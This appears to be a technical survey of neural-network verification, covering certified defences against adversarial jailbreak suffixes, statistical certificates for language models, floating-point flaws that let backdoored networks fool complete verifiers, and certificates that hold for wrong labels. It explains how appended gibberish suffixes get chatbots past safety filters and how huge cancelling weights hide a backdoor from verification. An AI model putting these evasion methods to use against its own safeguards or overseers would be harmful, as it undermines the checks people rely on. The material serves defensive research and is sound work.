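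In their experiments, replacing one word of a sentence with a WordNet synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. Any sound verifier, however precise, has to reject a region that contains such a replacement. Some of these changes are probably harmless, because several next words may be equally suitable. WordNet also lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so a replacement can alter the sentence's meaning. Separating harmless changes from harmful ones would require a better specification than "the next token stays the same".

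### Filters that erase and check

Chatbot developers often put a classifier in front of the model to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 researchers showed that an automated search can find token strings, often gibberish, that make a chatbot comply with a harmful request when appended to it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proposes erase-and-check, a procedure that gives a guarantee against such additions without analysing any network's weights.

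The program runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on, removing up to d tokens. It refuses the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If the filter recognizes a request P as harmful and an attacker appends at most d tokens to it, one of the versions is exactly P, so the program refuses. This holds for every possible suffix of up to d tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ suffixes of 20 tokens. The argument also holds for a filter of any size, as long as it always gives the same answer to the same text.

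The paper covers three kinds of attack, and the amount of computation depends heavily on where the attacker may add tokens. The table shows how many versions the filter has to check for a prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20.

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Anywhere, scattered | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

With scattered tokens, the procedure is practical only for very small d, since even d = 3 requires 166,751 checks. Running time is the main limitation stated in the paper.

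The certificate applies only to harmful prompts that the filter already recognizes. It does not cover attacks that reword the request instead of adding to it, because erasing tokens does not restore the original wording. It also does not limit how many safe prompts the filter refuses, so a filter that refused everything would satisfy it. Each additional check is another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of versions and these errors were independent, it would refuse 19% of safe prompts after 21 checks each. Errors on nearly identical texts are not independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but the paper reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as d grows, especially with the language model Llama 2 as the filter.

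The filter refuses a prompt regardless of how the chatbot would have responded, so the method works for a chatbot of any size. The proof covers only the filter, not the chatbot's behaviour on prompts that get through.

### A finite list of prompts

Some uses of a language model involve so few prompts that a program can check them all. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, verify a model that chooses actions in a simulated task. Their tool prompts the model with a description of the current state and reads an action from the answer. It then adds every state that the action can lead to and repeats this until no new states appear. Storm, an existing verification program, checks the resulting states and transitions against a safety requirement, which may involve probabilities.

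For a robot and a moving obstacle on a 10 × 10 grid, there are at most 10,000 combinations of positions, and so at most 10,000 prompts. The proof establishes a closed-loop property, like the absence of collisions between aircraft, that covers the whole task. The tool treats the language model as a black box, so the model's size affects only how long each answer takes. But the proof assumes that the simulation accurately describes the real task and that the model has no memory of earlier steps. If the model remembered earlier observations, the number of possible prompts could grow exponentially with the number remembered. The model must also give the same answer whenever a state recurs, or the map from states to answers must include the probability of each answer.

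### Guarantees for random prompts

A statistical certificate gives up the claim about every input. Someone specifies a random procedure for generating prompts, such as choosing a question from a list and inserting a random phrase, and a rule for judging the answers. The program draws n prompts, runs the model on each and counts the failures. If there are none, then with 99.9% confidence the probability of failure on a new prompt from the same procedure is at most

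1 − 0.001^(1/n)

For n = 10,000 the bound is 0.07%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 6.9 million answers without a failure.

Conformal prediction, a related technique, computes a score for each of n random inputs. The score of one more input from the same source exceeds all of these with probability at most 1/(n + 1). Two tools in the 2026 verification competition, NNV and its successor n2v, offer conformal prediction as an alternative to proof. NNV's developers say that it scales better to larger networks and inputs, although its guarantees are only probabilistic.

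These methods need only access to the model, so they work for the largest commercial systems. Their weakness is that an attacker does not choose prompts at random. If 10⁸⁸ of the 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token suffixes made a model comply with a harmful request, random sampling would find one only about once in a million attempts. The certificate would be correct, but an attacker with a search program could still succeed every time, as with the handwritten digits of 2013. A model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger phrase would also pass.

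The certificate also depends on the judge's accuracy. If a second language model identifies failures but misses some, the bound applies only to the failures it detects.

### The distance to current models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models, so outsiders cannot say exactly how much larger these models are than those that can be verified. The table uses GPT-3 for comparison, OpenAI's flagship model in 2020, for which the company published a count of 175 billion parameters. DeepSeek, which releases its models' weights, reported 671 billion for V3 in 2024.

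| Network | Parameters | GPT-3 is larger by a factor of | What the bounds cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP classifier | about 4,200 | 41 million | a box around variants of one sentence |
| Larger vision transformer | 76,000 | 2.3 million | changes of 1/255 to every colour value |
| Small GPT-2 | 124 million | 1,400 | embeddings too close together to include a second text |
| Medium GPT-2 | 355 million | 490 | the same kind of region |
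| Largest of the five open models | about 2 billion | 90 | one layer at a time |

Besides covering a smaller model, the proofs for GPT-2 concern only short texts and at most the next token, whereas users give current models whole documents and receive answers of thousands of tokens. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of attention scores a verifier must bound. Faster hardware will help with some of this, but certification over a region that includes real paraphrases would still fail wherever the model changes its answer when a word is replaced by a synonym.

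## Verified networks that failed in floating-point arithmetic

A proof about a ReLU network assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers. A device that runs the network stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation. Most verifiers also round, which is why Katz and colleagues could not guarantee that Reluplex was sound. A certificate can therefore be wrong even if the mathematics behind it is right, either because the verifier made a rounding error or because the device computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

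### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most real numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits. It stores 1000 as 1.00 × 10³. Adding 1 gives 1001, which needs four digits, so the machine rounds the result back to 1000. The order of a sum then matters:

(1000 + 1) − 1000 = 0, but (1000 − 1000) + 1 = 1

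Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens with larger numbers. In the 64-bit format, which keeps about 16 decimal digits, 10¹⁷ can take the place of 1000. In the 32-bit format, which is common for image classifiers, 16,777,216 is large enough.

Ordinary networks have much smaller weights, so their rounding errors are tiny, but these errors still vary between implementations. A processor may split a long sum among its cores and add the parts in any order. Some fast convolution algorithms also replace the original sums with others that are equal only in exact arithmetic.

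### Wrong labels inside certified regions

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes each robustness query as a mixed integer program and solves it with Gurobi. They trained one small network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and ran both with five of PyTorch's convolution implementations. For each dataset, they picked 32 test images that MIPVerify had certified, at radius 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

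Because a certified image usually has some margin, Jia and Rinard darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. They then used the verifier to find the worst point in the ball around the darkened image, and added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until the network, running in floating-point arithmetic, gave a wrong label. The table shows how often this worked.

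| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default convolution | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, ordinary convolution | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd convolution | 7 | 25 |

In these 82 of 320 cases, the altered image lies exactly within the ball in which MIPVerify had reported that no such image exists. The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, which probably explains why it failed most often.

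Jia and Rinard deliberately moved every image to the edge of what the verifier could prove, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary test images. CROWN, the incomplete verifier based on linear bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits and for none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds leave a margin for small errors, so rounding has probably changed published certified accuracies very little.

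The margin does not protect against someone who designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN returned a false proof, and they found misclassified inputs for all five implementations. They also warn against trying to fix the problem by verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary, because nobody has bounded how far a floating-point verifier can be off, and the network's designer can scale its scores to magnify the error.

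### A backdoor that the verifier missed

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed how large the error can get when an attacker supplies the network. They took an MNIST classifier trained to be robust at radius 0.1 and added a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input pattern. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its answer to the next digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. This pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests would not trigger the backdoor.

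The trigger is well within the radius of 0.1 around every image, so the network is not robust around any of them. The correct error rate under attack is 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network. The backdoor depends on two weights of 10¹⁷ and −10¹⁷ that cancel, and a rounding error in the solver hid its effect, much as the 1 disappeared in the sum above.

The problem also occurred with solvers other than Gurobi. Zombori and colleagues also tested a tiny network containing little more than the switch, with 8,500 combinations of settings and three solvers, and MIPVerify missed the second class every time. A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, but they could spread it over 50 layers, with weights averaging between two and three in each. The verifier still failed in nearly all cases.

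Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence: changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but the two huge weights no longer cancelled exactly. This permanently disabled the backdoor in about half of the altered copies. In a copy where it still worked, MIPVerify found the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible, and the defence addresses only their own attack.

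### Networks that misbehave on one device

Verifiers that only propagate bounds do not rely on such a solver, so they do not have this weakness. In 2025, however, researchers published an attack that works even if the verifier analyzes the network correctly in exact arithmetic. They built classifiers that give the right labels in exact arithmetic and on some devices, but swap their two classes in one chosen environment. They claim that these networks provably mislead every sound verifier they know of.

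The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1 in exact and 64-bit arithmetic, but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer adds from left to right. A network can use such a sum as a switch. A verifier that assumes exact real arithmetic will correctly prove that the switch is always on, but the proof does not apply when the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic. Better bounds cannot solve this problem unless the verifier also models the device's arithmetic.

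### Ordinary bugs

Verifiers are also long programs, and they can give wrong answers even without an attacker. In the 2023 verification competition, no tool found a counterexample for a benchmark of vision transformers, and Marabou reported proofs for the entire benchmark. The proofs were unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used. Without a counterexample, the organizers could not detect this error by comparing the tools' answers.

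The 2026 competition used the same benchmark, and ACT quickly produced proofs for all of its questions. This could be a real advance, but the benchmark contains no question with an easily found counterexample, so a tool that answered "holds" every time might look just as good.

The competition even accepts such answers from tools that do not attempt a proof. SobolBox runs the network on selected inputs and refines the most promising ones. If none of the outputs it finds comes close to violating the property, it can report that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". They earn as many points as a proof unless another tool finds a counterexample.

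### Planted counterexamples

A benchmark with known answers can detect false proofs directly. The SAT ReLU networks do this with logic puzzles, and Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) do it with classifiers in *SoundnessBench*. They train a network to misclassify one chosen point near the edge of the ball around an image and to resist attacks everywhere else. They keep the wrong label's lead at the chosen point small, because a large lead would make the point easier for an attack to find.

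They then attacked each network from 1,000 random starts, with 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, and discarded every planted counterexample that either attack found. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs each. In two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than a thousandth away from an input with the correct label. The benchmark also contains images without planted counterexamples, so that developers cannot assume every proof is false.

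The table shows how many false proofs each verifier returned on the 206 planted cases, with a limit of 100 seconds each.

| Verifier | False proofs | Affected networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on ReLUs | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on ReLUs | 10 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | smooth activation function (tanh), vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
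| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The 2024 version of Marabou and PyRAT could not read the vision transformers, so they were tested on only 186 cases. A verifier that rarely proves anything also avoids false proofs. On the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved 25% of the cases without planted counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN proved 45%.

The bug in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds, and was unrelated to rounding. An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and outputs the average of each window. auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it returned wrong bounds without warning when windows overlapped. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect that the tool's connection to Gurobi caused its error, but the exact cause is unknown.

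Two tools that agree may share the same mistake. In 2026 SuperSimple used auto_LiRPA, as α,β-CROWN does, so agreement between the two adds little confidence in a proof.

The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with two networks and 60 questions. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it, so it is a better test of the other tools than of the team's own. ACT has a built-in check that needs no planted counterexamples. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether any value falls outside its computed bounds, which would mean the bounds are wrong. This should detect large errors such as the pooling bug, but it can miss an error that affects only a few inputs.

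### How to check a counterexample

Running the network once should be enough to check a counterexample, but rounding makes this harder near a boundary. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated the specification by up to a fixed tolerance, which Ladner and colleagues recognized as a mistake. For example, a network that returns its input unchanged satisfies the requirement that its output stay below 1.00005 for inputs between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, the input 1.0001 counts as a counterexample, so the organizers would have to accept both a proof that the requirement holds and a counterexample to it.

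In 2026 the organizers allowed no tolerance on the input. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of a standard program on a processor and checked the output. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and overrode any claimed proof. If the output came within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool that submitted the input got full points, but tools that had reported a proof were not penalized.

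This prevents a slightly enlarged region from refuting a true property. Disputes are still possible because the reference program also rounds. Near a boundary, it could return a violation that does not exist in exact arithmetic, and a verifier with a correct proof about the real-number function would then lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in such cases depends on the implementation.

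### Bounds that include rounding errors

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. On the three-digit machine, 1000 + 1 lies between 1000 and 1010, so (1000 + 1) − 1000 lies between 0 and 10. This range is wide, but it contains both the exact result and the rounded one.

In the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 competition report, only PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness. Their claim now covers only computation on CPUs. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT came third in 2025 on a machine without a GPU. In 2026 it ran on a machine with one, so the claim may not cover all of its 2026 results. Giving up GPUs would be a serious disadvantage for most of the leading tools.

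Careful rounding also accounts only for the order of operations that the verifier assumes. If the verifier computes (1000 − 1000) + 1, each step is exact and the range contains only 1. A device that adds the 1 before subtracting 1000 returns 0. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. Zombori and colleagues point out that when a device computes a sum in parallel, a proof has to hold for every possible grouping of the terms, and the number of groupings can grow exponentially.

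Another option, suggested by Jia and Rinard, is to make the network's arithmetic exact by restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If every product is a multiple of 0.01 and the total rounding error in a sum is below 0.005, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 0.01 gives the exact value, whatever the order of addition. Binarized networks are an extreme version of this idea, and their verification is already sound and complete. But developers have to train the network this way from the start, and by 2020 researchers had studied robust training for such networks much less than for ordinary ones.

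### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also output its reasoning for a small, separate program to check. In the example from the section on α,β-CROWN, the margin is y = 0.5 − 2f₁ + f₂, where f₁ = ReLU(x) and f₂ = ReLU(2x). For x ≥ 0, the ReLUs give f₁ = x and f₂ = 2x. The proof for this case is a list of three multipliers: 1 for the first equation, −2 for the second and 1 for the third. Adding the multiplied equations gives

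y − 2f₁ + f₂ = 0.5 − 2f₁ + f₂ − 2x + 2x

so y = 0.5, which contradicts a violation (y ≤ 0). The same multipliers work for x ≤ 0, where both ReLUs output zero. The checker only has to multiply and add fractions exactly and confirm that the two cases cover every x. It does not matter how the verifier found the multipliers, or whether it made rounding errors on the way.

Each case needs its own list, so a proof with a million splits contains about a million lists. Omri Isac and others published a verifier that produces such proofs in 2022. Zhou and colleagues note that each method of this kind works only with the verifier it was built for. None of the 13 tool descriptions of 2026 mentions checkable proofs. In principle, α,β-CROWN could save its final values of α and β for each case, since they play the same role as the multipliers here.

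### What a user still has to trust

A checkable proof would remove the need to trust the verifier, including closed-source components such as Gurobi. The user would still have to trust the files that describe the problem. Until 2026, the competition's specification format had no precise grammar. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. The new version has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

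The user also has to trust that the deployed network computes what the proof describes, and no certificate from the verifiers above establishes this for an arbitrary device. A mismatch between the two matters mainly for inputs very close to a decision boundary if the network comes from a reliable developer, but it could hide a backdoor if the supplier is unknown. Zombori and colleagues suggest guarding against their own attack by changing the weights slightly at random, verifying the altered copy, and approving that copy instead of the original.

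## Handwritten digits with valid certificates and wrong labels

A network can give a wrong answer even when its certificate is sound and the device computes exactly the function in the proof. Certified accuracy depends on every image within the radius showing the same thing as the image at the centre, and no verifier checks this assumption. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested it on MNIST digits and found that it failed at a radius for which other researchers had already published certificates.

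### Changing a digit inside its certified region

A network trained with CROWN-IBP had correct, certified answers for 87% of the test digits at an L∞ radius of 0.4. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this radius allows white ink to darken to 0.6 and the black background to lighten to 0.4. At a radius of 0.5, a uniform grey picture would lie in the ball around every digit, so no network could have correct, certified answers for images of two different digits.

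Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 random test digits with a program. The program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits, looked for one close to the test image, and moved the test image's pixels towards it as far as the radius allowed. One of the team also edited 50 digits by hand under the same limit. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unmodified digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified digits.

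At radius 0.4, people read a different digit in 37% of the images altered by the program and in 88% of those altered by hand. At radius 0.3, the shares were 21% and 26%. The certified network kept the original label for 96% of the program's images at 0.4, so its labels matched people's on only 63% of them. On the handmade images, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. When the original image had a certificate and people read the altered one as a different digit, the certificate guaranteed that the network would keep the original label and so misclassify the altered image.

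### Too sensitive or not sensitive enough

Ordinary adversarial examples show that a network is too sensitive, because its prediction changes when the input's meaning does not. Tramèr and colleagues call the opposite failure, in which the meaning changes but the prediction stays the same, an invariance adversarial example. They argue that requiring robustness within a fixed distance cannot prevent both.

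Suppose the input is a single number x, whose true class is "positive" above zero and "negative" below, and a network correctly classifies the test input 0.5. A certificate with radius 0.6 covers everything from −0.1 to 1.1, which includes the true boundary, so a network with this certificate wrongly classifies −0.05 as positive. A radius of 0.4 avoids this problem because it covers only 0.1 to 0.9, but a network with that certificate may still classify x = 2 as negative. Including 2 would require a radius of 1.5, and the region would then extend down to −1. A network that returns the sign of x makes no errors but fails the robustness test at radius 0.6.

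The difficulty disappears if the distance is aligned with the classes, meaning that every input of the same class as x is closer to x than any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem. Anyone who had such a distance could store one example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance that is 0 for two inputs of the same class and 1 otherwise.

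A network can be robust beyond the true boundary and still score well on test data when its inputs have more than one feature, as real inputs do. This cannot happen in the one-dimensional example, because the regions of radius 0.6 around 0.5 and −0.5 overlap, so no network can be certified at both points. Suppose each input also has a second number, 1 or −1, that nearly always matches the class in the collected data but matches it hardly more often than chance elsewhere. A network that uses only this second number scores well, and its answer stays the same under any change of up to 0.99 to both numbers. An attacker who moves the first number from 0.5 to −0.1 therefore changes the true class but not the network's answer. MNIST has features of this kind. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in that collection, but presumably poorly in handwriting in general.

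Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against attacks of increasing radius. The larger the radius, the less often the network's labels for the altered digits matched the labels people gave. Among digits altered at radius 0.4 that people labeled differently from the originals, an ordinary network matched the human label 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a network designed for robustness, did so 8% of the time. Including small rotations and shifts in the training improved these results, but the networks trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary one.

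### Counterexamples that people reject

The same mismatch makes verifiers report faults where there are none. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and asked whether a domain expert would accept its counterexamples. In one, the verifier altered a 0 until the network classified it as a 6, but the altered image does look like a 6.

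Checking thousands of images by hand is impractical, so they used a group of other classifiers in place of the expert and accepted any label that about 30% of the group gave. By this standard, 48 of the 695 counterexamples (6.9%) for one MNIST network at radius 0.03 were not real errors, nor were 12 of the 615 (1.95%) for a CIFAR-10 network. When they checked both sets by hand, the totals rose to 79 for MNIST (11.4%) and 35 for CIFAR-10 (5.7%). The paper prints 12.86% for MNIST, which does not match its counts.

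The proposed remedy is to change the specification. If the group of classifiers gives both 1 and 7 as possible labels for an image, the network may output either one anywhere in the ball, and only another label counts as a violation. This reduced the share of rejected counterexamples for the MNIST network to 22 of 682, or 3.2%. However, the specification now depends on the labels from nine other networks, which were wrong about 57 of the 695 images in the hand check.

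### Large certificates for wrong labels

An attacker can also change an image enough to leave its certified region and still get a certificate for the altered image. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduces the Shadow Attack, which searches for altered images that have both a wrong label and a large certified radius. The attack penalizes changes that shift the overall colour, vary abruptly between neighbouring pixels, or affect red, green and blue differently, but it doesn't limit their L2 or L∞ size. This produces smooth light and dark shading that people tend to overlook.

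Against randomized smoothing, the attack adjusts the shading until the base network, averaged over 400 noisy copies of the altered image, gives the wrong label. It tries each wrong label in turn and keeps the best result. Most noisy copies then get the same wrong label, so the smoothing formula returns a large radius. One altered photograph of a black swan received the label "hook" with a large certificate. The table shows the mean certified L2 radius for ordinary and altered images.

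| Images | Noise σ | Ordinary images | Altered images, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, an operator who rejected every image with a small certified radius would reject ordinary images more often than altered ones. Ghiasi and colleagues claim that altered images have larger average radii in every setting, but on ImageNet this holds only at σ = 0.25. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels on ImageNet, which may partly explain the difference from CIFAR-10.

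The attack also works against deterministic certificates. Eight CROWN-IBP networks trained for radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 gave correct, certified answers for an average of 28.8% of ordinary images and wrong, certified answers for 32.7% of the altered images.

All these certificates are true, because the network gives every image within the radius the same label as the altered image. The true label of a new image is unknown, so the local robustness formula has to use the network's own. A network that answers "3" to every input is therefore robust at every input and every radius. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in certificates, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that a network that is confidently wrong at some input stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Certifying correctness would require the true answer at the moment of prediction, and they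 know of no method that comes close.

Certified accuracy avoids the problem only for test images, which have human labels. Even then, people labelled only the image at the centre of the ball, and researchers assume the label holds for the rest. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) stresses that certificates cannot detect tampering, because an altered image can have one too. A certificate can even help an attacker, who can skip searching within the certified radius. The paper's attack uses certificates and finds the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks.

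### Attackers who ignore the distance

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already questioned whether any real attacker is limited to small changes. They surveyed more than fifty papers on defences, nearly all of which assumed that the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε in some norm. The papers often justified this limit on security grounds, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers had to make changes nobody could notice. People who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers accept the visible changes. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

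Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a sharp, 20-pixel-tall vertical pen stroke sideways by one pixel turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. The L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is √40, or about 6.3, although the digit looks the same.

To see how little a norm-based defence might cover, researchers tested the strongest MNIST defence of the time, a network trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3 that nobody had broken within that limit. Its accuracy fell to zero when they changed only background pixels more than two pixels from the pen strokes, which left every digit readable. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the network, typically after about six attempts. A larger radius would not have helped, because a ball big enough to contain these altered images also contains images of other digits.

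The paper also describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images and waits for a mistake. Defences that lower standard accuracy, as certified training does, make this easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented. He argued that an error an attacker can find reliably matters more than the total number of errors, and that developers should weigh the two by how often they expect an attack. In a comparison reproduced in the paper, one defended network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

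### Regions based on meaning

One response is to specify the changes that should not affect the label and certify robustness to those. The rotations of an image form a curve in the space of images, with the angle as the only unknown. A box around that curve would contain many smeared images that no rotation produces, so it is better to treat the angle as the input and bound each pixel as a function of it. In 2019 Mislav Balunović and others computed linear bounds of this kind. With one unknown, splitting the range into small intervals is also practical, as it was for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. A person still has to choose the range, because a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9.

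Camera motion has up to six unknowns, three for position and three for direction, and the verifier also needs a model of the scene to compute what the camera would see. These regions can still be very small, as in the robot benchmark, where the movements are a hundredth of a millimetre. Aviation needs much larger ones. The main example in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a photograph. Its answer should change with the aircraft's sideways offset and angle, but not with the time of day or the choice of runway. A ball around one photograph cannot express this difference, because dusk changes almost every pixel without changing the correct answer, while a small sideways shift does change it.

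Nobody can write a formula for how dusk changes an image, but a generator network can learn such changes from examples. If the generator g produces an image from a short list of numbers z, and f is the classifier, the verifier can prove that f(g(z)) stays the same for all z near some starting point. Haoze Wu and others proposed certificates for real-world distribution shifts along these lines in 2022. As in the benchmark that estimates distances from generated images, the proof covers real changes only as well as the generator models them.

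*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to photographs of birds and to networks that first predict a list of named concepts, then derive the label from them. For these networks, the noise flips each concept at random, and the certified radius is the number of concepts that can be flipped without changing the predicted label. More noise sometimes increased the certified radius while lowering accuracy, so a certificate over a more meaningful region still guarantees only that the label is constant, not that it is correct.

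*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses a different distance, which measures how far a change moves an image in "unsafe" directions, those that lead to other classes. In the ideal version, the true label never changes within distance 1, so any change in the classifier's answer there is a real error. Computing the ideal distance requires knowing where the other classes lie, the obstacle Tramèr and colleagues identified.

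### The case for small distances

A classifier that agrees with people must give the same label to images that people label the same, so a counterexample at a radius too small to change the meaning is a real fault. This argument justifies small-distance robustness even if a ball doesn't capture meaning, but only when the radius is small enough. On photographs, the usual radii probably are in most cases. Tramèr and colleagues cite research in which changes of 25/255, about three times the larger usual radius of 8/255, reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. The hand check by Afzal and colleagues suggests that roughly one counterexample in 18 is disputable at about 8/255. On MNIST at 0.4, requiring the same label throughout the ball is wrong for many digits, so higher certified accuracy there can mean a worse classifier.

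Small distances also make a convenient testbed. According to Gilmer and colleagues, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced them in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Defences have mostly not carried over, since the best ones optimize the chosen norm directly and do little against other changes. The case for this testbed is stronger for verifiers, because the linear bounds and case splits that researchers refined on image classifiers now also settle the ACAS Xu properties, which do not concern small changes.

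A stable output is sometimes useful in itself. If a network's output can change by at most L times the change in its input, a sensor error of size e moves the output by at most L·e, whatever the correct output is. Brau and colleagues present such bounds as a way to stop errors from growing as they pass through a system. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses certified constancy to protect personal data, because someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which input in the ball produced it. Neither use depends on where the boundaries between classes lie, but a stable output can still be wrong.

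Most developers want to know how a network behaves on the inputs it will receive. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that they are typically not interested in a single ball and would ideally like to understand robustness in all the "relevant" ones. The paper's method saves time by verifying groups of similar balls together, but the user still has to decide which inputs are relevant and what the correct label is for each.

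## Proofs that cover every input: small controllers and toy transformers

If a proof covers every input that a network can receive, nobody has to decide which balls are relevant. Such proofs exist for some small networks, mainly controllers that read a few physical quantities and transformers trained on a task with a finite list of inputs. They are the main exception in a field that mostly proves local robustness. The ACAS Xu proofs of 2017 covered large regions, but each concerned one type of encounter and one advisory.

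### Regions that a controller never leaves

A controller must keep a system safe indefinitely, but a verifier cannot simulate the system forever. Control engineers instead look for a set of safe states that is forward invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, the controller's next action keeps the system in the set. A system that starts in such a set stays in it forever, so the verifier only has to check a single step from each state.

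For example, let x be the difference in degrees between a machine's temperature and its target. Left alone, the difference doubles every minute, and a controller can add or remove at most one degree per minute. A network with two ReLUs computes the correction u, and x′ is the difference one minute later:

x′ = 2x + u, where u = 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1)

For x between −0.5 and 0.5, the network returns −2x, which brings the difference to zero. Outside that range, the correction stays at its limit of one degree. Suppose the machine is safe when x lies between −2 and 2. This safe set is not forward invariant, since 1.5 leads to 2 and then to 3. The interval from −1 to 1 is forward invariant. If x is between 0.5 and 1, the next state is 2x − 1, which lies between 0 and 1, and the negative side mirrors this. A machine that starts at 1.01 reaches 1.64 after six minutes and 2.28 after seven,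 so a six-minute simulation would look safe.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe such a region with a second network V, which returns a number of at most zero for the states inside it. If h(x) ≤ 0 means that state x is safe, the two conditions are

V(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ h(x) ≤ 0

V(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ V(x′) ≤ 0

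In the example, h(x) is |x| − 2 and V(x) can be ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1. V(x′) is then also a ReLU network with input x, so an ordinary verifier can search the whole range of states for a violation.

Training V on sampled states usually produces an invalid region. The fit is never exact, and the common training formula discounts future violations, which would make the region too large even with an exact fit. Yang and colleagues therefore collect counterexamples, train V on them, and repeat until the verifier finds none. But a network that is positive everywhere also meets both conditions, because its region is empty. In some of their experiments the region shrank until it disappeared, so they penalized V for excluding safe states from which the system enters the region in one step.

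They obtained verified regions for all nine of their control tasks, which have two to six state variables. Verification time typically grows exponentially with the number of variables, and verifying a fairly small network for a four-variable system could take more than two hours. The method also requires piecewise linear dynamics, so for a nonlinear system the proof applies to a piecewise linear model and does not establish how far the real system deviates from it.

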